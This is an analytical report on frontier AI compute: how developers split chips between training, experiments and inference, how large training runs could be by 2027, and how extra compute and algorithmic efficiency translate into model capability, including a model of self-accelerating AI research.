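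OpenAI spent only about $500 million of the $5 billion on final training runs for the models it released. The rest went on trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive of the released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values of 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 give a cost of about $390 million.

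Final training runs also took a minority of R&D compute spending at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on R&D compute in a year. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the two companies' stock-market filings. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose compute Denain and Wu could only estimate roughly.

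These percentages are shares of spending. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while researchers fix errors, whereas engineers try to keep every chip in a final run busy. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. Sacra puts OpenAI's inference costs that year at $8.4 billion, or 52% of its reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion. OpenAI's audited accounts suggest a larger share for R&D. Zitron reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D and $6.05 billion for the cost of revenue, a split of 64% to 36%. But its payments to Microsoft totaled $17.2 billion, more than its whole reported cloud bill, so they probably cover more than compute.

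In 2026 the balance seems to have moved towards R&D. Sacra gives a projection of $14.1 billion for OpenAI's inference costs, which is 28% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute, though the two numbers may come from different versions of OpenAI's plans. The evidence for Anthropic is better. Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's IPO filing that serving paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic says customers wanted more compute than it had, so it was evidently reserving chips for research while turning business away.

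The AI 2027 forecast assumed a more detailed split for the leading company. Dean calls this part of his work a best guess rather than an informed forecast.

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| AI systems doing research | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
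| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean's 28% for serving customers in 2026 is very close to the figures for both companies. His split within R&D looks wrong, at least for 2024. He gave training runs 40% of all compute and experiments 4%, while according to Epoch AI's figures, final runs took about 7% of OpenAI's total spending. Some of the gap comes from definitions, because Dean's training runs can include models that OpenAI never released, but this is unlikely to explain a nearly sixfold difference.

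### Calculating the size of a run

The compute that goes into a training run is a simple product:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilization × seconds

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP per second at 16-bit precision, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Consider a run on 100,000 H100s, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5, that lasts 116 days (10 million seconds) at 40% utilization:

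100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 1.00 × 10⁷ = about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Now suppose OpenAI has 14 million H100e and gives 20% of them, or 2.8 million, to one run for 120 days. Utilization is 35%, because a larger cluster is harder to keep busy:

2,800,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 1.04 × 10⁷ = about 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That is some 500 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, which is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Training in 8-bit numbers would double the second run to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and on Rubin chips the gain would be more than fourfold. A forecast with no stated numerical precision can easily be off by a factor of two.

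Assuming that a training run uses 20% of the stock seems reasonable, since GPT-4.5 would have used between 20% and 50% of OpenAI's chips. OpenAI had roughly 200,000 H100e in the middle of 2024, partway through its growth from 103,000 to 386,000. A run can use a large share of the chips for a few months and still account for a small part of the year's spending, because the run ends and the stock keeps growing.

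A developer with fewer chips can also train for longer, and Dean's forecast includes a run of nearly a year. But chips and training methods improve in the meantime, so a company that spends a year on one run may finish with a model that a rival could train faster on newer hardware.

### The largest runs so far

Developers have mostly stopped publishing the training compute of their best models. Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips and days used to train GPT-4.5 imply between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 16-bit precision and 40% utilization. Dean estimates that OpenAI's largest training run of 2024 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

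OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, was probably smaller than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that continuing the trend of earlier GPT models would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than even GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic and regarded this as a disaster.

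Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to OpenAI's focus on post-training, in which a pretrained model learns to reason and carry out tasks. Scaling up post-training as well would have taken more time, and competition was intense. GPT-5 probably still cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

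Forecasts of training runs based on chip stocks can be too high. OpenAI's chip stock more than quadrupled in 2025, while its flagship training run apparently shrank. Dean had expected the leading company to finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025, but GPT-5, released that summer, fell well short of this.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, so its prediction is hard to check. One outside estimate of pretraining compute for the largest models of 2026, possibly including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, is 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 8-bit precision. It assumes that a developer could spare 200,000 H100s, or a similar amount of Trainium2 capacity, for three months at 40% utilization. Anthropic has not disclosed anything that confirms this estimate.

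### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Training compute for the largest language models has been growing 4- to 5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Starting from 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025, that trend would reach 6 × 10²⁷ to 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027.

Assuming its projected chip stock grows smoothly, OpenAI had about 4 million H100e at the start of September 2026 and will have 10.6 million a year later in the 12 GW case. The table shows how much compute a 120-day training run at 35% utilization could use starting on either date, with only the chips available then.

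| Run | Stock at start (H100e) | With 20% of stock, 16-bit (FLOP) | With 30% of stock, 16-bit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2026 | 4.0 million | 2.9 × 10²⁷ | 4.3 × 10²⁷ |
| September to December 2027 | 10.6 million | 7.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |

Training at 8 bits would double these figures, putting the 2026 run on Epoch AI's trend and the 2027 run at the low end of that trend.

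Published forecasts vary more widely:

| Forecast | Run or model | Training compute (FLOP) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | finished by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 16-bit |
| Dean, April 2025 | finished by March 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 16-bit |
| Posted online, 2025 | late 2026 | at most 1 × 10²⁸ | 16-bit |
| Posted online, 2025 | late 2027 | at most 1–4 × 10²⁸ | 16-bit |
| Posted online, mid-2026 | models of 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷, pretraining only | 8-bit |
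| Posted online, mid-2026 | models of 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷, pretraining only | 8-bit |

All four online estimates come from the same forecaster. The estimates made in 2025 were ceilings, based on the largest clusters a company might conceivably build: 2 GW of Blackwell chips for 2026 and 1 to 4 GW of Rubin chips for 2027. A year later, the forecaster assumed that a company would pretrain its 2026 model on only 300 MW and its 2027 model on 1 GW. Pretraining also ends months before release, so a model released in 2026 may reflect late-2025 hardware.

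Dean's run for March 2027 now looks too large. It would need 1.9 million H100e for about a year, starting in April 2026. On the projections used here, OpenAI's stock would average about 4.4 million H100e over those twelve months, so the run would occupy 43% of its chips all year. Anthropic has fewer chips, so the run would take an even larger share of its stock.

The largest run to finish by the end of 2027 will more likely be around 10²⁸ FLOP. It could be two or three times larger if a developer trains at 8 bits and commits a third of its chips to the run. It could also be much smaller if developers decide, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5, that the chips are more useful elsewhere.

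### Making chips at several sites work together

A run with 2.8 million H100e would need about 2.3 GW of IT power if it used GB200s. No site had much more than 1 GW in November 2026. The whole Abilene campus, with about a million H100e, could perform about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 120 days at 16 bits. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP therefore needs more than one site, unless the developer trains at 8 bits and accepts a longer run.

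The difficulty is communication. In pretraining, groups of chips hold copies of the same model and process different text. Each group computes gradients, which indicate how the model's parameters should change. The groups must combine their gradients before starting the next step, so one slow connection can delay the whole cluster.

OpenAI has already trained one model, GPT-4.5, across more than one cluster. Lockwood's notes, *GPT 4.5*, quote OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the compute "was not available as part of one cluster". Dean had thought OpenAI's data centres were too poorly connected for a run larger than one cluster of about 100,000 H100s. Tootoonchian doesn't say how far apart the clusters were, so GPT-4.5 is weak evidence about training across hundreds of miles.

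A rough calculation suggests that long distances are manageable. Imagine a 2 GW training system with about 9,000 Rubin racks, divided between two sites. The model has 80 trillion parameters, and its gradients take up one byte each, or 80 terabytes. If every rack processes 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in each step, a step takes about 2.7 seconds. To exchange the gradients in the same time, the sites need a connection of:

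80 terabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 2.7 seconds = about 240 terabits per second

One pair of optical fibres can carry 30 to 70 terabits per second, so four to eight pairs would be enough. More precise gradients might raise the requirement to about 70 pairs, but overland cables contain hundreds. The signal's travel time is negligible compared with a 2.7-second step. But a developer has to arrange the fibre in advance, which is easier for a company like Google that already has data centres near its new sites.

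The exchange also halves utilization in this example if the chips wait while the gradients travel. The developer can exchange gradients less often by processing more text in each step, but beyond a certain point the extra text does little to improve the correction. The system already handles around 300 million tokens per step, compared with 16 million in the main phase of Meta's Llama 3.

Hardware failures become more frequent as the number of chips grows. Suppose that each GPU interrupts the run once in five years on average. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would then stop every 26 minutes, and one with a million would stop every 2.6 minutes. Engineers save the state of the model regularly so they can restart from the last copy, but with a million GPUs they might not finish restarting before the next failure, so the system has to keep running without the broken parts. When asked what he would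 need for the next tenfold increase after GPT-4.5, Tootoonchian named fault tolerance.

### Whether there is enough data

A larger model also needs more text. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Most large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters, called active parameters, to process each token. Evidence from Llama 3 and from research on mixtures of experts suggests that training on about 120 tokens per active parameter makes the best use of compute when an eighth of the parameters are active.

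At that ratio, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would ideally train 3.7 trillion active parameters on about 450 trillion tokens. A developer might have 200 trillion different tokens, perhaps half from text and the rest from images, video and sound. These figures are assumptions, since nobody outside the companies knows how much data they hold.

A shortage of this size wouldn't prevent the run. The developer could make the model 1.5 times the ideal size, with 5.6 trillion active parameters, and train it on the 200 trillion tokens one and a half times. This would use the same compute, but the model would be somewhat worse and would cost more to run.

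Developers can also use part of their chip stock to generate training data before a run starts. Dean guessed that OpenAI used about 20% of its compute in 2024 to generate synthetic text. In his example, GPT-4o produces 500 trillion tokens and OpenAI keeps the best sixteenth, about 30 trillion. Another 5 trillion come from Orion, the internal name for GPT-4.5.

### Memory and the size of a model

Developers also have to be able to serve the model they train. With many users at once, generating each token requires reading nearly all of the model's parameters from memory. This works best when the whole model fits inside one scale-up domain, a group of chips connected by very fast links. With a larger model, each request passes through several domains in sequence, and each transfer adds delay.

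The following estimate shows how strict the limit is. Half of the memory holds the model, at 4 bits per parameter, and the other half holds the text that the model is working on for its users. If a domain takes t milliseconds to read all its memory, one pass through a chain of N domains takes:

t × (N + 1) ÷ 2 milliseconds

For a speed of 80 tokens per second, with three tokens from each pass, the pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds.

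| Scale-up domain | Memory (terabytes) | Time to read it all (ms) | Longest chain | Largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 H100s | 0.64 | 22 | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 13.4 | 24 | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 20.7 | 36 | 1 | 21 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 20.7 | 13 | 4 | 83 trillion |

These are upper limits because the calculation leaves out network delays. Storing the model at 8 bits would halve the limits. A GB300 rack has more memory than a GB200 rack but reads it no faster, so it can't serve a larger model at this speed.

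In late 2025 the online forecaster argued that this limit was delaying OpenAI's larger models. OpenAI still served most of its users from eight-GPU servers, while Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 systems had 6 to 8 terabytes of memory in each domain. The forecaster expected that OpenAI would have to keep its flagship model small until it had enough GB200 racks, in mid to late 2026. It would then fall behind again, because Google and Anthropic were about to get TPUv7 groups with 50 terabytes each, enough for models with tens of trillions of parameters. Nvidia would not catch up until 2028 or 2029.

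GPT-4.5 fits the first part of the argument. Lockwood's notes list its price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o. The timing of GPT-6 Astra also fits, since it came out in September 2026, while the Abilene site was roughly doubling in size. But OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait, and because it doesn't publish model sizes, it's unclear whether Astra is much larger than GPT-5.

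Other evidence counts against a strict limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek served its V3 model on groups of 320 GPUs in 40 separate servers, so careful engineering can spread a model well beyond one domain. The argument also implied that xAI had enough GB200 racks to serve Grok 5, with 6 trillion parameters, to its relatively few users from early 2026. Yet SpaceXAI was still releasing versions of Grok 4 in August, and if Grok 5 was late, the cause was something other than memory.

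The prediction that Nvidia's customers would stay behind until 2028 has held up worst. By mid-2026 the same forecaster had calculated that GB200 racks could serve models of up to 27 trillion parameters, and guessed that the largest models of 2026 had about 10 trillion. At 4 bits, 10 trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes, which fits in a single GB200 rack. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Mythos 5, far less than OpenAI charged for GPT-4.5. Memory probably did make very large models expensive in 2024 and 2025. With Blackwell racks now widely available and Rubin racks arriving, training compute is more likely than memory to be the limit in 2027.

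### How reinforcement learning changes the hardware

Post-training increasingly relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Dean assumed that post-training would take 40% of the compute for training runs in 2024, 60% in 2026 and at least 90% in 2027. He expected no large pretraining runs in 2027.

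Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts, which is inference. During inference, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so utilization is low. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, though the appendix to their article gives 1–10% for the latter. At 10% utilization, the 100,000 H100s in the first example would complete only 10²⁶ FLOP in 116 days instead of 4 × 10²⁶. Two runs can use the same chips for the same time and differ fourfold in FLOP, so FLOP is a poor measure of how much of its chip stock a developer has committed to a run.

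Memory speed matters more than arithmetic for this work. A GB200 GPU does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100 but reads memory only about 2.2 times as fast, using Dean's average of 3.6 terabytes per second for the H100. Rubin reads memory about six times as fast as an H100, and does four times as much 16-bit arithmetic and nearly nine times as much 8-bit arithmetic. Dean expected the leading company to have its own inference chips in 2027, with twice the H100's ratio of memory speed to arithmetic speed.

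Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread across sites. Separate data centres can generate attempts independently, send them to the cluster that updates the model and receive new parameters periodically. They don't have to exchange gradients every few seconds. A developer could use older Hopper chips or small rented sites for the attempts, if the model fits on them, and keep its best-connected cluster for the updates.

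But more chips don't necessarily make such a run faster. The model has to finish its attempts before it can learn from them, and a hard programming task can take hours. Extra chips let the model make more attempts at the same time, but they don't shorten the longest one. Faster memory does, so a developer in a hurry may prefer a few new racks to many old ones.

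## What more compute adds to model capability

The largest training run to finish by the end of 2027 will probably use around 10²⁸ FLOP, perhaps 25 times as much as GPT-4.5 used. How much that improves the model depends on which stage of training gets the extra compute. Researchers can predict the effect fairly well for pretraining, but much less is public about reinforcement learning.

### The scaling law for pretraining

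A model's pretraining loss measures how poorly it predicts text. The loss for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The overall loss is the average over many tokens.

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained many models of different sizes, including one called Chinchilla, and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from too small a model, and the third from too little text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments.

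Training compute C is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. With the best choice, the formula becomes:

L = E + k ÷ C^γ, where γ = αβ ÷ (α + β)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinchilla study found a γ of 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss (everything except E) by 30%, since 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70. A run with 25 times the compute of GPT-4.5 would have a reducible loss 39% lower than GPT-4.5's.

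The exponent depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 in their own experiments on small models. At that value, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by only 19%. The formula also applies only if the developer has enough new text, and there may not be enough at 10²⁸ FLOP.

### From loss to test scores and useful work

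A 30% cut in reducible loss can be a small change in total loss. If the irreducible part is 1.9 and the reducible part is 0.3, ten times the compute lowers the total from 2.2 to 2.11, or by 4%. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, but the answer to a mathematics problem may depend on a few hard tokens. A small change in the average can therefore have a large effect on capability or almost none.

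Benchmark scores also respond unevenly to improvement. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is an S-curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))

The constant a sets how steep the curve is. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a steepness of 4 and a difficulty of 2.65, GPT-4 would score about 1%, GPT-4.5 10% and GPT-5 50%. The second step in capability is only slightly larger than the first, but it adds 40 points to the score instead of 8.

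Epoch AI uses this method, with larger numbers, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A high ECI doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test from November 2026 in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two models with the highest ECI.

To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues compared Llama models of different sizes within each of three generations. Meta had trained the models in each generation with the same methods and data. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in ln(compute), so ten times the compute adds 0.39, about two-thirds of the capability difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

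### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Outsiders can't draw a similar curve for reinforcement learning. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished and that there is little data on how much compute developers use for it.

The best available figure is indirect. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth about ten times the pretraining compute. Ho and colleagues' scale suggests a similar or larger gain. GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released later in 2024, has 2.28. At the average slope for Llama models, that difference is worth about 21 times the compute:

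e^((2.28 − 1.77) ÷ 0.168) = about 21

This comparison can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning and thinking for longer, because o1 does both. OpenAI may also have made other improvements between the two models. And we can't predict from the gain of introducing a new method how much the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would add.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point increase in a model's ECI score helps a research project as much as 16–35% more inference compute. They use a slope of 6.5 ECI points per unit of ln(training compute), so ten times the training compute adds about 15 points. To get the same benefit from the model trained with less compute, a developer would need roughly 9 to 90 times as much inference compute. The inference estimate is weak because it relies on a 2023 study of older models and combines results from different tasks.

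### Physical compute and algorithmic efficiency

Models also improve because developers get more out of each operation. Researchers measure this efficiency gain as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If a developer uses four times as many operations, and its improved training methods need only a third as many for the same result, its effective compute grows 12-fold.

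The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is that pretraining efficiency grew about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues found 6-fold growth, with a range from 1 to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, with 80% confidence that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, found 16- to 60-fold growth.

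These estimates measure different things. The 3-fold figure covers only pretraining and ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. MIRI's estimate covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training.

The two estimates also follow different models. Ho and colleagues looked at models that were the most capable when they came out, while MIRI took a fixed level of capability and looked for the model that reached it with the least compute. Developers who are catching up have an advantage because they can train on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, and Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate. MIRI's figure is therefore a better guide to how fast a follower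 can catch up than to how fast the frontier moves.

MIRI's data also leave out proprietary models whose training compute nobody has estimated well. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author agrees this is a weakness but expects that it makes the result too low.

The wide range in Ho and colleagues' estimate comes mostly from the slope they measured in Llama models. They divide the observed progress between compute and efficiency, so the less capability compute adds, the more progress efficiency must account for. The first two Llama generations imply that efficiency grew 5-fold and 4-fold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold.

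| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× (1–50×) | the most capable models at release |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2–50×) | all training, a best guess |
| MIRI | 16–60× | catching up to a fixed capability, 2023–2025 |

Epoch AI thinks much of the gain in "algorithmic" efficiency comes from better training data, so the name may be misleading. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same.

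An efficiency gain of between 3-fold and 10-fold a year seems most plausible for frontier models. In Ho and colleagues' central figures, the most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year, of which efficiency contributed about 0.30. Compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to account for the other 0.25, which agrees with Epoch AI's separate estimate of 4- to 5-fold growth in training compute.

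### Efficiency gains that need scale

Compute and efficiency may not be independent, although multiplying them together assumes they are. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations raised efficiency by the same factor at every scale tested, and the total gain at small scale was less than 10-fold.

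The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network, grows with compute because the transformer's loss falls with a steeper exponent. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. Two changes account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale: the switch to transformers, and the better balance between model size and amount of training text that came from the Chinchilla study. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny budget by current standards, the total gain would be only about 20-fold.

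Efficiency can therefore appear to grow even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues' modern transformer becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM because developers train it with 4.1 times as much compute each year. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. If compute only doubled each year, the 63% would fall to about 27%, and if compute stayed flat, it would fall to zero.

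The evidence for this is limited. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and that the conclusion extrapolates from them by five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested historical data for changes in the exponents and found them negligible, though the data were noisy. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

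Another possible explanation for the result, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers found methods that work at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they might look for methods that work better at the existing scale.

### Time horizons and slower compute growth

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that their scale predicts this horizon fairly well:

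time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The formula explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. At the frontier's average pace of 0.55 units a year, horizons double about every four months. Increasing compute tenfold, with everything else unchanged, makes the horizon about 4.2 times as long.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found a smaller effect. In Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, the time horizon grew as compute to the power of 0.454, so ten times the compute makes it 2.8 times as long. Returns seemed to diminish slightly for the largest models. The paper estimated most of these horizons from benchmark scores.

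Their main result concerns what happens if compute grows more slowly. They assume that experiments are the only input to better algorithms, and that ideas may become harder to find:

yearly improvement in efficiency ∝ (efficiency)^(1−β) × (experiment compute)^λ

Eventually, efficiency grows at a rate proportional to the growth of experiment compute. Training compute and efficiency both drive the horizon, so if compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, growth in the horizon halves too. When Whitfill and colleagues also counted human researchers, whose number kept growing as before, horizon growth fell by about 45% instead of 50%.

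They applied this to OpenAI's September 2025 spending forecast, in which compute grows at nearly its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. The table shows how much later three milestones would arrive than if the past trend continued.

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

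Harder milestones are delayed more because a larger share of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If returns to compute diminish, as results from the largest models tentatively suggested, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

The dates are probably too late. Whitfill and colleagues started from METR's long-run trend of horizons doubling every seven months, but Ho and colleagues found that capabilities grew roughly twice as fast from April 2024. OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since then. The delays are more informative than the dates, provided that experiments do limit progress.

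### More chips for experiments and automated research

A larger chip stock allows larger training runs, and it also allows more experiments and other research work, which use most research compute. Developers also use more and more of their chips to run AI systems that write code and do research tasks. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

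H100e figures understate how much newer chips help with running AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

AI systems appear to be speeding up research, but it is hard to say by how much. In a survey for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold increase in their productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported a 1.4- to 2-fold increase. People tend to overestimate such gains. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives a more objective measure, based on the public code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. The share of working days on which contributors added code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

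Whether AI systems that do research make models improve faster depends on what limits research. If experiments are the limit, these systems will produce more ideas than the laboratory has chips to test. Gundlach and colleagues' findings support the view that experiments are the limit, since researchers can't recognise an innovation that works only at large scale without running large experiments. If labour is the limit, AI systems can speed up research by writing code faster, designing better experiments and learning more from small ones.

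The two views lead to very different results if a developer gets ten times as much research labour from AI but no more compute for experiments. If every unit of labour needs its own experiments, research output doesn't rise. If labour and compute can partly replace each other, and labour has a weight of 0.67, output rises 4.7-fold (10^0.67). Whitfill and colleagues use this weight for OpenAI, which they take from an earlier estimate.

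Past data can't settle the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues report that a study of how easily labour can replace experiments was inconclusive. Staff and compute have both grown quickly at the leading laboratories, so their effects are hard to separate. A laboratory could measure each effect by randomly assigning more compute to some teams and more researchers to others, but this would be expensive.

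### Whether AI research can accelerate itself

Better AI can speed up research, which leads to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would make progress accelerate without any growth in compute or human staff. In their model, that happens if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of ln(efficiency) > 1

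They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research staff and experiment compute have also tripled. They use 6.5 for the last number, assuming that efficiency raises capability as much as compute does. Each ECI point would then have to raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had little clear effect on programmers' productivity when it came out in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff are right about their fourfold gain, productivity rose 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). METR's survey would imply only 2–4%. Engineers' productivity gains also overstate the gain for research as a whole, because experiments take up part of the work.

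But the 15% threshold is very uncertain because it depends on how much capability research adds each year when compute stays the same. Ho and colleagues put this at 0.3 units, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. The same relative uncertainty would put the threshold between 9% and 46%. The most optimistic productivity figure would already meet a 9% threshold. The productivity gain from each point of capability is also probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

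An acceleration might not last, because AI may improve only some parts of training, such as code that runs inefficiently on the chips. If that code already runs at 50% of the possible speed, perfecting it can only double its speed. Progress would then return to the pace of the parts that AI can't improve.

Fast progress also doesn't prove that the loop is sustaining itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show that high research productivity can produce rapid progress without self-amplification, and that increasing difficulty can end self-amplification. If developers learn from one another's improvements, the whole field can also pass the threshold for self-amplification even when no single company does.

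For now, a larger chip stock probably helps research more by supporting both experiments and AI labour than it would by supporting only one of them. The evidence doesn't support treating automated research as a replacement for compute growth in 2027, but automated research could quickly become one if the gain per ECI point keeps rising.

### Growth of four times a year, two times a year, or none

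The table compares three rates of compute growth under two assumptions: that efficiency keeps improving at its past rate regardless of compute growth, or that all progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model. The ECI figures use Cunningham and colleagues' slope of 6.5 and a 3-fold yearly gain in efficiency. The doubling times use Ho and colleagues' central estimates.

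| Compute growth per year | ECI points per year, efficiency independent | ECI points per year, efficiency tied to compute | Doubling time of horizons, efficiency independent | Doubling time of horizons, efficiency tied to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 16 | 16 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2× | 12 | 8 | 5–6 months | 8–9 months |
| None | 7 | falls towards 0 | 7–8 months | no steady doubling |

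These figures assume that training runs and experiments keep a constant share of the chip stock, that past relationships hold, and that automated research does not speed up progress. Sixteen ECI points is the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

If OpenAI reaches 12 GW at the end of 2027, its stock of compute will have grown about threefold a year since 2025. At that rate, the best models would gain 13 to 14 ECI points a year, and their time horizons would double about every five months. The two assumptions about efficiency give nearly the same result, so the choice between them matters little for 2027 unless compute growth falls well short of the projections.

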